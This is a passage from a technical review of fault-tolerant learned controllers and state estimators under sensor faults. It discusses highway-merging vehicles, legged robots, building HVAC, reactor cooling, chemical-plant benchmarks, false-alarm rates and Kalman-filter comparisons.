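To prepare a policy for silent faults, the program has to add errors without marking them. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) does this with four simulated vehicles merging onto a highway. One vehicle receives a false position and speed for a neighbour. During training, a second network learns to choose the most harmful errors within a fixed limit. Each vehicle also has a recurrent network that learns from the simulator's correct answers to estimate whether a reading is false and what the true value is.

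Training on random errors prepared the system poorly for errors chosen by an adversary. When Shi and colleagues trained the full system on random errors and then trained an adversary against it, the average reward fell from −0.14 to −5.72. The collision rate rose only slightly, from 12.9 to 13.3 per cent, but merging took longer. Training against the adversary from the start gave a collision rate of 12.5 per cent under adversarial errors, close to the 11.3 per cent of an ordinary policy without any faults. The ordinary training method gave 22.9 per cent against the same adversary.

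The fault detector found 95.8 per cent of the false readings, and 99.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its estimates cut the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m. The same detector might miss a slow drift, which is much harder to recognise than a sudden error of 9 m.

A modest constant bias can disable a policy. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) added 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second, to the turning rate measured by a simulated four-legged robot. An existing policy that had walked successfully in all 16 undisturbed episodes then failed to walk as commanded in all 16 episodes with the bias. They also tested a simple detector of unusual readings on 20 types of sensor fault, and it never raised an alarm.

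A better monitor compared the readings' influence on the robot's movements with their normal influence at the same point in its stride. When it raised an alarm, it corrected or replaced the suspect reading and left the policy unchanged. This increased the number of successful episodes from 259 to 382 out of 640. The monitor raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes. The result may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of their 22 main faults after seeing how well their diagnosis method worked on them, and the improvement was larger on those faults than on the rest.

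## Simulation experiments on process plants and buildings

Process plants and buildings respond to a false reading over minutes or hours, so a learned controller has more time to cope with one than it would on a robot. But it often has fewer other instruments to check the reading against. Simulation experiments have tended to test failed valves, lost feeds and sensor errors lasting a few minutes more than sensors that stay wrong.

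### Random temperature readings in a building

Earlier fault-tolerant controllers for buildings mostly corrected a fixed bias in one temperature sensor. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, also wanted to handle brief, severe errors such as those a cyberattack could cause. Their controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Every 15 minutes it sets the flow of cooled air to each zone to keep the temperature between 20 and 24.4 °C at a low energy cost.

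Two more networks check the temperature before it reaches the DQN. A predictor estimates the present indoor temperature from the last 20 minutes of readings and airflow settings. A selector compares this estimate with the sensor's reading and passes on whichever is probably closer to the truth. In training, false readings chosen at random between 10 and 40 °C replaced 10 per cent of the temperature history for the predictor and 30 per cent for the selector.

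Xu and colleagues tested the system in EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, with August weather from Riverside, California. The baseline was a standard DQN without the two checks. The table shows the percentage of time outside the comfort range, averaged over the zones. The shares of false readings in the five-minute runs are approximate, because they depend on whether two runs can overlap.

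| Building | False readings | Standard DQN | DQN with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One zone | 60%, scattered | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| One zone | About 60%, in five-minute runs | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Four zones | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Four zones | 40%, scattered | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| Four zones | About 40%, in five-minute runs | 18.9 | 3.8 |

The checks helped in every case with false readings, but violations were nearly four times as frequent with five-minute runs of false readings as with scattered errors. The standard DQN did equally badly with both, probably because it uses only the current reading for each decision. The predictor and selector also use earlier readings, and a run of false ones corrupts the most recent of these. Their training had included only scattered errors.

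With 40 per cent scattered errors, maintaining comfort in the four-zone building also cost 16 per cent more in energy than it did without faults.

Most of these errors are easy to recognise, since a room cannot warm by 10 °C in a minute. A simple filter, such as the median of the last five readings, might therefore have done well too, but Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with one. If 20 per cent of readings are false at random, three or more of any five are false only 6 per cent of the time, so the median would usually be about right.

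A constant sensor bias is much harder to handle. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias and drift made up more than 25 per cent of the faults in one common type of air-conditioning unit, but they tested neither. Their predictor uses past readings from the same sensor, so its estimate would probably contain much of the bias, and the selector would have to choose between two similar, wrong temperatures.

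### Adversarial errors in a reactor cooling loop

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) simulated a submarine reactor that has lost its coolant pump. The coolant still circulates because hot liquid rises and cooled liquid sinks. The model has two legs with four heaters each, which represent the reactor's power. The policy tries to keep as many heaters on as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. It receives the vessel's tilt and the last three readings from a single temperature sensor in each leg.

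During training, an algorithm altered the readings by up to 1 K, in the direction that made the policy least certain which action to choose. The tests used larger errors of the same kind. With errors of 4 K, the temperature stayed below the limit after an initial transient, but larger errors pushed it over. The baseline policy, trained without false readings, lost reward faster as the errors grew. A third policy, trained with random errors, ran fewer heaters when the temperature was near the limit.

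These errors can change direction at every step, so they resemble noise more than a failed instrument. A sensor that always read 4 K too low would be a different test, because a policy that kept the reading just below the limit would keep the true temperature above it.

Montana and colleagues also approximated the policy with a decision tree to make its rules readable. One rule turns on all eight heaters when one leg appears much hotter than the other, which could be dangerous if a sensor failed. They argue that this hardly matters because the physics of the loop keeps the two temperatures close together, but a sensor stuck at a low value could produce these readings while both legs were overheating.

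### Stuck valves and lost feed

Other studies of fault-tolerant plant control do not include sensor faults. *Machine Learning for Industrial Processes* (Nian, 2020), a University of Alberta thesis, describes a project with Imperial Oil on stuck valves. The simulated plant is a distillation column that separates methanol from water. One valve controls the reflux, the condensed product that flows back into the top of the column, and the other controls the steam that heats the bottom. The sensors have random noise but no faults.

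A learned detector checks for changes in a valve command without a matching change in composition, and raises an alarm after ten mismatches in a row. A second learned controller then recommends new setpoints for the equipment that still works. Nian trained both parts separately for each test case. In one case, the reflux valve stuck just as the operator lowered the target for methanol at the top from 100 to 90 per cent. The learned controller used the steam valve to reach the new target within 60 minutes. Without the controller, the methanol content stayed at 76 per cent.

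Nian also compared the learned controller with MPC, using the same detector for both.

| Controller | Root-mean-square error | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a perfect model | 21.6 | 46 minutes |
| The same MPC, poorly tuned | 22.4 | 66 minutes |
| MPC with a 5% model error | Not given | Never recovered |
| Learned controller | 22.4 | 42 minutes |

The learned controller also recovered when Nian trained it on the model with the 5 per cent error. The comparison with MPC is probably biased in the learned controller's favour, because the thesis describes a standard technique that lets MPC correct such errors but does not mention using it in the MPC that was tested.

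These results do not apply to sensor faults. A stuck composition sensor would produce the same mismatch as a stuck valve, because in both cases the command changes and the reading does not. Nian's detector could therefore report a valve fault, and the controller would start changing the steam flow to correct a composition that might be fine.

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, also tested a process disturbance. They simulated the partial loss of one feed in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant. Their hybrid controller adds the output of a learned policy to that of a PID controller. They trained it on a 65 per cent disturbance, then tested it on the same disturbance and on a 70 per cent one it had not seen. The table shows average rewards for controllers that received a single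 flow reading, with zero as the best possible score.

| Controller | 65% disturbance | 70% disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned policy that first imitated the PID controller | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| Hybrid | −1.85 | −6.25 |

The PID part helped most on the unfamiliar disturbance, where the learned policy alone could not restore the normal flow. It would not protect as well against a false flow reading, because both parts of the hybrid use that reading.

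Adding more readings made learning harder. When the policy received all 41 of the plant's measurements, ordinary training gave an average reward of −20,702, compared with −14,942 for PID. Simply adding this kind of policy to the PID controller was no better, at −21,845. The best version scored −14,274, but it had to imitate the PID controller first and act only when a statistical model classified the plant's state as abnormal. Abbas and colleagues note that earlier attempts to control this plant with reinforcement learning also struggled to match conventional controllers. A policy can use one instrument to compensate for another only if it learns to use both, so the poor result with 41 uncorrupted measurements suggests that such a policy may not tolerate sensor faults well.

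Newer methods also address equipment faults. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control* (2026, title shortened) uses knowledge-grounded LLM agents to propose new setpoints for a simulated chemical reactor with a weakened pump or a cooling valve that cannot open fully. The system tests each proposal in a simulator before accepting it.

### Missing readings in fluid flow and wastewater

*Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026) uses a learned forecaster to replace missing sensor readings in a simulated fluid flow. After the sensors switch off, the forecaster predicts each new reading from its own earlier predictions and the control inputs, and the controller runs on these predictions. The forecaster's mean relative error on test data was 0.19 per cent. This is active control of an announced fault, since the software must be told which readings to replace.

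Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, tested much longer outages, but their system is a simulator for operators, not a controller. An operator enters a plan for aeration and valves, and the simulator predicts how the plant will respond over roughly the next 33 hours. It learned from two years of data from the Avedøre treatment plant, in which 43 per cent of the values were missing.

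The simulator starts each prediction from the last 512 time steps of plant data. At the typical interval of two minutes, this is about 17 hours. Simethy and colleagues took 64 periods with complete readings and hid some of the most recent ones:

- Hiding ammonium for the last two hours or so raised the prediction error by 2.2 per cent for ammonium and 1.6 per cent for nitrate.
- Hiding ammonium and oxygen for about six hours raised the ammonium error by 5.1 per cent.
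- Hiding ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen for about 12 hours raised the errors by 6.3, 9.6, 3.6 and 2.8 per cent respectively.

Even in the longest outage, the simulator had about five hours of older readings from the hidden sensors. Its input also marked which values were missing, as it had throughout training. The test therefore shows tolerance only of gaps that are marked as missing, and a sensor that stuck for 12 hours could degrade the predictions more. The small increase for nitrous oxide is also less impressive than it looks, because even with complete readings the simulator did not reliably beat the assumption that nitrous oxide would stay constant.

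A policy could in principle be trained in a learned simulator like this, but accurate predictions are not enough for that. In two test periods, raising the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 increased the predicted ammonium, and lowering it by 0.2 reduced it. One would expect the opposite, because bacteria need oxygen to convert ammonium. Simethy and colleagues warn against reading these responses as causal effects. Possibly the plant's own controls supplied more oxygen when ammonium was high, and the simulator learned to associate the two. A policy trained on it might then learn to reduce oxygen when the bacteria needed more.

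### Constant bias and integral action

Only two of these learned controllers, the building controller and the reactor policy, were tested with false sensor readings, and neither was tested with a constant bias, a slow drift or a reading stuck for hours. Two studies are far too few to show how learned plant controllers cope with silent faults, but a short calculation gives the effect of a constant bias on a simple feedback loop.

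Many temperatures and concentrations settle at a new value when a valve moves, unlike the level in the example tank. Let *x* be the true deviation from the setpoint, *u* the valve adjustment, *d* a constant disturbance and *K* the plant's gain. The plant settles at *x* = *Ku* + *d*. A proportional controller with gain *k* and a sensor bias *b* applies *u* = −*k*(*x* + *b*). Together, these equations give

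*x* = *d*/(1 + *kK*) − *b* · *kK*/(1 + *kK*).

With *kK* = 4, 20 per cent of the disturbance remains and 80 per cent of the bias reaches the plant. Integral action removes the disturbance completely but passes on the full bias. The two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so no tuning of this loop can reduce both. A learned policy that uses only this reading has the same trade-off near the setpoint, where its response is roughly linear.

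Some learned controllers include integral action by design. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to adjust the constants of two PID controllers on a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements. On a partly unfamiliar series of setpoints, this combination scored −1.33, fixed PID controllers −1.77 and a purely neural policy −2.08 (higher is better). The combination will probably follow a biased reading as closely as an ordinary PID controller does.

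Near the limits of a process, even a small sensor bias can cause a growing error instead of a constant offset. In this reactor, a hotter jacket first increases the concentration of the desired product, but above about 390 K a second reaction starts to consume it. Suppose the setpoint is just below the highest concentration the reactor can reach, and the sensor reads slightly too low. The reading then never reaches the setpoint, so the integral term keeps raising the temperature. Once the concentration passes its peak, each further increase in temperature destroys more product and makes the error larger.

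The reactor was difficult to control there even with an accurate sensor. Both the fixed PID controllers and the first version of the learned controller became unstable, with scores of −6.81 and −4.04. Further training that covered this region improved the learned controller's score to −2.07. Training with biased sensors could similarly teach a policy to stay away from the peak, but the policy would then make less product whenever the sensor is accurate.

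### Slow processes, few instruments and late samples

Slow dynamics make sensor faults harder to recognise. In Nian's distillation column, the composition at the bottom does not respond to a change in reflux for 7 minutes, then takes another 11 minutes to complete 63 per cent of its change. If the composition sensor stuck just before the reflux changed, its readings would therefore look normal for at least 7 minutes. By comparison, the network on the four-legged robot with an arm identified a faulty joint in about 0.05 seconds.

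Slow processes also make it impractical to learn from scratch on the plant itself. In a separate experiment, Nian trained a policy for a wastewater plant on about 384 years of simulated operation, which took two hours of computing. A simulator can run through slow sensor faults just as quickly, and it need not simulate every drift in full. A thermometer that drifts by 1 °C in a month changes by only 0.03 °C in a day, so for one-day training episodes, a program can draw a random constant bias at the start of each episode.

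This would give a policy experience with biased readings, but the policy would still need other information to correct them. The walking robots had several joint sensors and could often do without some of them, whereas the reactor cooling loop has one thermometer per leg and the one-zone building has one indoor temperature reading. Adding instruments can be expensive. *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control* (2026) reports that ammonia and nitrate sensors in wastewater plants are costly and need regular maintenance. The paper's aim is to use such sensors less, which would leave even fewer readings for cross-checking.

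In many plants, laboratory samples are the best independent check on sensors, but the results arrive late. If an operator takes a sample every eight hours and the laboratory needs four hours to analyse it, the latest result describes the plant as it was between 4 and 12 hours ago. If a composition sensor drifts by 0.1 percentage points a day, a correction based on that result is off by at most 0.05 points, which is often acceptable. But if the sensor reading jumps just after a sample, the controller may use the wrong reading for almost 12 hours.

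To use a late laboratory result, the controller has to compare it with the sensor's reading from when the sample was taken, not the current one. At one reading a minute, a result that arrives four hours after sampling has to be compared with the reading from 240 steps earlier. The building predictor uses 20 past readings, the reactor policy three and the Tennessee Eastman policy two, so none of them could make this comparison from its inputs. A longer memory would solve this, but a simpler solution is to have ordinary software store the old readings, subtract the laboratory result from the matching one, and give the policy the difference and its age as two extra inputs.

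## Simulated plant benchmarks and what a good score shows

Few studies test learned plant controllers with false readings, perhaps partly because of the standard benchmarks. Researchers tend to use the faults that come with a benchmark, and none of the documented faults in the best-known chemical benchmark is a sensor fault.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Downs and Vogel (1993) introduced the Tennessee Eastman process benchmark in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*. It simulates a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper, with 12 valves and 41 measurements. Nineteen of the measurements are composition analyses, which arrive only every 6 or 15 minutes, with a delay equal to that interval.

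The program has 20 built-in disturbances, which Cortes dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) list in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*. In *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (2015), Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali identified three that the original had left unnamed and added eight more.

| Number | What changes | Sensor faults |
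|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Sudden changes in feed composition, feed temperature or cooling water temperature; loss of a feed or of feed pressure | 0 |
| 8–12 | Random variation in feed composition, feed temperatures and cooling water temperatures | 0 |
| 13 | Slow drift in the reaction rates | 0 |
| 14–15 | Sticking cooling water valves | 0 |
| 16–18 | Random variation in the stripper's steam supply and in heat transfer in the reactor and condenser | 0 |
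| 19–20 | No description | Unknown |
| 21–28 | Random variation in feed temperatures, feed pressures and cooling water pressure | 0 |

None of the 26 described disturbances is a sensor fault, although *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (2024) lists sensor faults among the benchmark's scenarios. A high score on this plant therefore shows that a method can handle changed feeds, changed heat transfer and sticking valves. Abbas and colleagues, for example, tested their hybrid controller on the partial loss of a feed.

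A programmer can add a sensor fault with a few lines of code between the plant model and the controller. The revised model makes scoring easier because it calculates production costs both from the measurements and from the true internal values. But if researchers choose different biases and starting times, their scores are not comparable.

Even the built-in disturbances sometimes differed between studies. The original program drew measurement noise and random disturbances from a single sequence of random numbers. Numerical solvers that calculate the measurements more often use up more of the sequence, which changes the disturbances. Bathelt and colleagues ran one scenario with three solvers and got clearly different reactor pressures and temperatures. Their version of the program uses separate sequences for the noise and the disturbances.

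### Wastewater plants and PC-Gym

The wastewater benchmarks model sensors more realistically. *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) documents the basic version, which has five biological tanks and a settler. Its default controllers regulate oxygen in one tank and nitrate in another.

Every sensor belongs to one of six classes. A class A sensor, such as an oxygen probe, registers 90 per cent of a sudden change within a minute. Classes B and C take 10 and 20 minutes, and each is split into a continuous class and one that reports every 5 minutes. Class D covers batch analysers, which report every half hour. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the sensor's maximum reading. For an oxygen probe with a range of 0 to 10 g/m³, that is 0.25 g/m³, or an eighth of the setpoint of 2 g/m³. All users load the same noise file, so differences in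 score are not due to random differences in the noise.

The sensors in BSM1 are slow and noisy, but they never fail. Rosen, Rieger and colleagues (2008) supplied the faults for two successors of BSM1 in *Adding realism to simulated sensors and actuators*. Each of their sensors is in one of seven states: working, drifting, offset by a constant, stuck, dead, reading with the wrong gain (a wrong scale factor), or under calibration. At each time step, the sensor randomly stays in its state or moves to another. If a breakdown lasts 251 steps on average, the probability of staying broken for another step is 250/251. Only calibration ends a drift or an offset, and a wrong gain begins only when a technician makes a mistake during calibration. The size of each error is also random.

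Rosen and colleagues fitted this model to 286 days of readings from an ammonia sensor at the inlet of a Swedish plant. The record contained 15 breakdowns, 102 calibrations or other service stops, and a few periods of wrong gain. They were sure it also contained drifts, offsets and stuck values, but they could not identify these because the ammonia level varied so much, so they set the probabilities of these faults to zero. Controller tests on the fitted model therefore include no drifting or stuck sensors unless the researcher adds those faults by hand.

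*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer set of test plants for reinforcement learning, including a stirred reactor, an extraction column and a crystalliser. Users can add measurement noise, limits that the controller must respect, and process disturbances such as a change in feed concentration. The paper's list of main features does not mention sensor faults. The paper compares each policy with a model predictive controller that knows the true state and the future disturbances. This comparison works well for noise, but with a biased sensor the gap in performance would combine what the policy failed to learn with what no controller could have learned from the readings.

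### Data from real equipment

Recorded data avoid a simulator's simplified physics, but they don't necessarily contain sensor faults either. The PRONTO data come from an industrial-scale rig at Cranfield University that pumps air and water through a pipeline and up a vertical pipe. Tan, Stief and colleagues explain in *Multiphase flow facility case study technical report* how they produced four process faults. They opened one valve by hand to leak air, closed another to block it, opened a bypass to divert the flow, and lowered the flow rates until the water rose in slugs. The control system's logs also recorded sensor failures and alarms about the sensors' condition, though the team was still investigating what triggered some of them.

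The rig also behaved in ways a simple simulator might miss. In one leak test, the flow in the pipe disappeared when the team opened the valve from 20 to 30 degrees, so they went back and used smaller steps.

*Damadics Benchmark* combines a simulator of a control valve and its pneumatic drive with recorded data from a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland. *Industrial PID control loop data repository and comparison of fault detection methods* (Bauer, Auret and Di Capaci, 2019) collects data from many industrial control loops and tests detectors of problems such as oscillation and saturated valves. The 3W data set from Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, contains recorded, simulated and hand-drawn examples of rare events in oil wells, such as a safety valve closing without reason. Its labels describe what happened in the well but don't identify which instruments gave wrong readings.

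Like all recordings, these can test a detector but not a new controller.

### How a test can flatter a method

In a common set of Tennessee Eastman test runs, every fault begins after exactly eight hours, according to *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025). A program that ignored the measurements and raised an alarm at hour eight would get a perfect score. A network that receives the time, or can count steps, could learn to do the same.

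The eight fault-free hours in each test run are also too short to measure false alarms, because they add up to only seven days over 21 runs. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days would have a 93 per cent chance of raising none in that time.

The size of the faults also matters. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) uses simulations with a single fault at several strengths, for example 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. For each fault, it keeps the first 100 successfully completed runs at the highest strength. This leaves out weak faults, which are the hardest to detect, and runs that end early, which may be the most dangerous.

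Real faults also overlap. *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that equipment drift typically occurs together with process drift, and that engineers can mistake one for the other. A detector trained on one fault at a time has not been trained to separate them.

Most benchmarks leave out maintenance. On the Swedish ammonia sensor, service stops outnumbered breakdowns by about seven to one, and each looked like a sudden drop in the reading. A detector trained on data without calibrations would probably raise an alarm at most of these stops. Short runs can also hide sensor drift. BSM1 scores the last seven days of a two-week simulation. If an oxygen probe drifted upwards by 0.02 g/m³ a day, its error after two weeks would be 0.28 g/m³, about the same as the noise. After two months the error would be 1.2 g/m³, and the controller would hold the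 true oxygen level at 0.8 instead of 2 g/m³.

A subtler problem is that a detector trained and tested on data from the same simulator learns relations between instruments that hold exactly in the test. On a real tank, flowmeter errors can hide a level drift that a mass balance would expose in a simulation with perfect flowmeters. TuLAUT's *SLIDe*, a simulated steam line in a boiler, includes sensor faults but gives participants only fault-free data, which reduces the advantage of training on the test faults.

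Finally, a detector can score very well and still notice a fault too late. Suppose the level sensor on the example tank sticks at the start of a 48-hour run, just after the valve closes, and the detector notices an hour later. It flags 98 per cent of the faulty readings, but during the hour it missed, the level rises by 2 m and the tank fills.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Consider a detector that catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of fault-free days. If half of the days in a test set contain a fault, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. Now install it on a sensor that fails once in two years:

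false alarms in two years = 730 × 0.01 = 7.3,

correct alarms in two years = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

About seven false alarms occur for every true fault, so only 12 per cent of alarms are correct. In a plant with 200 such sensors, technicians would investigate two false alarms a day and still miss five faults a year. To make half of the alarms correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.13 per cent of days, or about one false alarm per sensor every two years. On a sensor that broke down as often as the Swedish one, the original detector would do quite well, with roughly two false alarms and 14 correct ones over the same 286 days.

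Published scores often hide poor performance on fault-free samples. Cortes dos Santos and colleagues trained a neural network on all 52 Tennessee Eastman variables and reported an accuracy of 87.2 per cent, but its balanced accuracy, which gives the faulty and fault-free classes equal weight, was 65.0 per cent. The paper describes faults as the rarer class, but its figures fit a data set with 20 faulty samples for every fault-free one. If that is right, the network raised an alarm on about 60 per cent of the fault-free samples, and a program that always reported a fault would have been 95 per cent accurate.

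A low false alarm rate can also mislead when a detector runs often. *Analytics of Heterogeneous Process Data* (Stief, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested a statistical detector on the Cranfield rig. One of the detector's two indicators caught between 43 and 99 per cent of the faulty data, depending on the fault, with a false alarm rate of 4 per cent. Because the process data arrive once a second, this rate would produce about 140 false alarms an hour unless the software combined neighbouring ones.

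### What a benchmark does support

Simulation is the only safe place to test severe sensor faults, since nobody should jam the temperature sensor of a working reactor to test a neural network. This is a good reason to test in simulation, and to test much worse faults than most researchers do. However, the success rate measured in simulation is not an estimate of the success rate in a plant.

A benchmark can rank methods under the faults it contains if they all face the same disturbances and noise. The ranking may not hold on another plant, just as the order of the fault-trained policies reversed between two simulated robots. A benchmark can also rule methods out, and failures in simulation are stronger evidence than successes. If a policy cannot handle a constant bias in a simulator with simple physics and known noise, there is little reason to expect it to handle one in a refinery.

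### A minimal test protocol

A test of a learned controller would support broader claims if it followed these steps:

1. Define every fault by a formula. Include a constant bias, a growing drift, a stuck value and a loss for each important sensor, and leave the mask unchanged for silent faults.
2. Draw the start, size and duration of each fault at random. Let some faults last as long as a repair would take, and let some coincide with a process disturbance or a second fault.
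3. Run many fault-free days, with calibrations. If a detector raises no false alarm in 3,000 simulated days, its true rate is below one in 1,000 days with 95 per cent confidence.
4. Test on a different version of the plant from the one used in training, with other valve characteristics, flowmeter errors and reaction rates. A simulator written by another team would be better still.
5. Keep the controller running after the fault, and score it on the true state: the time outside safe limits, the largest deviation and the cost.
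6. Give the same faulty readings to simple alternatives, such as a PID controller with a median filter or an observer.
7. Train each policy several times, and report the result for each fault separately, including the worst.
8. Run any detector on months of recorded data from a real plant, and count its alarms.

The first seven steps require only computing time and some programming, but the eighth also requires a plant's cooperation and someone who can find out which alarms were real.

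## Comparative tests: learned estimators, Kalman filters and moving-horizon estimation

Several of the designs above put an estimator between the sensors and the policy, so that the policy receives an estimate of the state instead of raw readings. Kalman filters and moving-horizon estimation are the classical methods, and neural networks can now do part or all of the same job. The networks often outperform the classical methods in published comparisons, but some of these gains disappear when researchers tune the classical filter as carefully as the network.

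### The Kalman update

A Kalman filter predicts the state and then corrects the prediction with the reading *y*. For a single state,

prediction: *x̂*⁻ = *ax̂* + *u*, *P*⁻ = *a*²*P* + *Q*,

correction: *x̂* = *x̂*⁻ + *K*(*y* − *x̂*⁻), *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻, with *K* = *P*⁻/(*P*⁻ + *R*).

*P* is the variance of the estimation error, and the minus sign marks values computed before the reading arrives. *Q* and *R* are again the variances of the plant's disturbances and the sensor noise. Suppose the filter predicts a temperature of 50 °C with a variance of 3, and a thermometer with a noise variance of 7 reads 60 °C. The gain *K* is 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3, so the estimate is 50 + 0.3 × (60 − 50) = 53 °C, and its variance falls to 2.1.

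If the reading never arrives, the estimate stays at 50 °C with a variance of 3. With *a* = 1 and *Q* = 0.9, the variance then grows by 0.9 at every further step without a reading.

A constant sensor bias carries over into the estimate. If the true temperature stays at 50 °C and the thermometer always reads 60 °C, the estimate is 53 °C after one reading, 55.1 °C after two and 59.7 °C after ten. The variance stays at 2.1, which implies a typical error of 1.4 °C, but the actual error is nearly 10 °C by the tenth reading.

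### Rejecting an outlier

An outlier rule compares the residual with its expected size. In the example, the expected standard deviation is √(3 + 7) = 3.16 °C, so a residual of 10 °C is 3.2 standard deviations. A filter that rejects residuals beyond 3 standard deviations would ignore the reading and keep the estimate at 50 °C. *NIR-EKF* (2026) applies a rule based on this kind of ratio to several sensors at once. It uses the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which handles a nonlinear plant by linearising the model around the latest estimate.

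The filter can also limit the correction. If it treats any residual above 6 °C as 6 °C, the estimate moves to 51.8 °C. Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, derive such a filter that also handles sudden shocks to the plant. It usually needs only one or two iterations per reading.

These rules work for spikes but only delay the effect of a constant bias. Each rejection increases the uncertainty of the filter's prediction, so the filter accepts larger residuals. In the example, it rejects the first two false readings and accepts the third, which takes the estimate to 54.1 °C. An engineer could make the filter reject such readings forever, but it would then also reject correct readings after a real jump in temperature.

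### Moving-horizon estimation

A Kalman filter never revises its earlier estimates. A moving-horizon estimator recalculates the whole recent past whenever a reading arrives. It looks for the sequence of states over the last *N* steps that minimises

(*x*_(*k*−*N*) − *x̄*)²/*P* + Σ *w*ⱼ²/*Q* + Σ *v*ⱼ²/*R*,

subject to *x*_(*j*+1) = *f*(*x*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ) + *w*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ = *h*(*x*ⱼ) + *v*ⱼ,

*x*_min ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*_max and |*w*ⱼ| ≤ *w*_max.

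The first term, the arrival cost, summarizes what was known before the window. The *w*ⱼ are disturbances in the plant and the *v*ⱼ are errors in the readings, so the estimator has to attribute each unexpected reading to one or the other. A missing reading drops out of the sum. The limits are the main advantage over a Kalman filter. If nothing in the plant can heat the liquid by more than 1 °C per step, the estimator must attribute most of a jump from 50 to 60 °C to the thermometer.

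Squared errors still give a single bad reading a lot of influence. Take a constant temperature and the readings 50, 50, 60, 50 and 50. If we ignore the arrival cost, the best fit is the average, 52 °C. Deniz, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions*, replace the square with a cost that grows more slowly. For one setting of its shape, the cost of an error *r* is

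*r*²/√(1 + 2*r*²).

The penalty for an error of 10 is now 7 instead of 100, and the best fit is 50.1 °C. But if the last three of the five readings are 60 °C, the best fit jumps to 59.7 °C, because the estimator treats the two correct readings as the outliers.

Deniz and colleagues let the estimator choose the shape of the cost function for each reading, with a penalty that stops it from discounting every reading. They tested it on a simulated tractor and trailer whose satellite positions contained outliers. Over 1,000 runs, the mean squared position error was 13 to 17 per cent lower than with a fixed shape, but the calculation took nearly four times as long. A simpler version that tried only three shapes did slightly better when the noise was normally distributed. All the tested versions used a robust cost function, so the results do not measure its advantage over a squared-error one. The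 estimator was also given advance information about which sensors could produce outliers, which may not be available in a real plant.

### What a learned estimator learns

The simplest learned estimator is a recurrent network that turns readings directly into a state estimate, without a model of the plant. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) tested one trained on simulated 20-step sequences from a linear system. On new sequences of that length, its mean squared error was within 1 decibel (dB) of the Kalman filter's. On 200-step sequences, it was 80 dB higher, a factor of 100 million.

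KalmanNet, their own design, keeps most of the filter:

1. The known model predicts the next state and the next reading, as in an EKF.
2. A recurrent network receives differences, such as the residual, and outputs the gain *K*.
3. The filter adds *K* times the residual to the predicted state.
4. In training, the algorithm compares the estimate with the true state and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

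KalmanNet needs no values for the noise covariances *Q* and *R*, but it doesn't calculate the error covariance *P*. On the 200-step sequences, its error was within 0.01 dB of the Kalman filter's error, which is the lowest possible for that system.

A third type also learns the plant model. One network converts the readings into hidden variables that follow a simple, usually linear, rule. A Kalman filter then tracks these variables, and another network can convert them back into readings. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned linear model of this kind for systems whose equations are too complex to specify.

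Neural networks can also assist a moving-horizon estimator. *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation* (2024), a literature review, describes one for heating and ventilation that uses only three neurons. The review could not rank the two main network types because it found no direct comparison of them. Most of the accuracy comparisons below are with Kalman filters.

### Misaligned sensors and wrong models

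Learned estimators do best when the model is wrong in a consistent way. Revach and colleagues simulated a chaotic system with three variables and rotated its sensor readings by 1° without correcting the filters' models. In one low-noise test, the rotation raised the mean squared error of the extended Kalman filter (EKF) 17-fold, while the error of KalmanNet, a learned estimator, was only about twice that of an EKF with aligned sensors.

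The EKF baseline was reasonably well tuned, since Revach and colleagues usually searched a grid of values for *Q* and *R* when the model was wrong. But the EKF had no way to estimate the rotation, whereas KalmanNet had trained on data that contained it. In a simpler linear test, the researchers estimated the sensor's alignment from the training data and gave the corrected model to KalmanNet, which reached the lowest possible error. A Kalman filter with the same correction would presumably have come close to that error. For a fixed calibration error, KalmanNet's advantage may therefore come from having data with known true states, which can improve either kind of filter.

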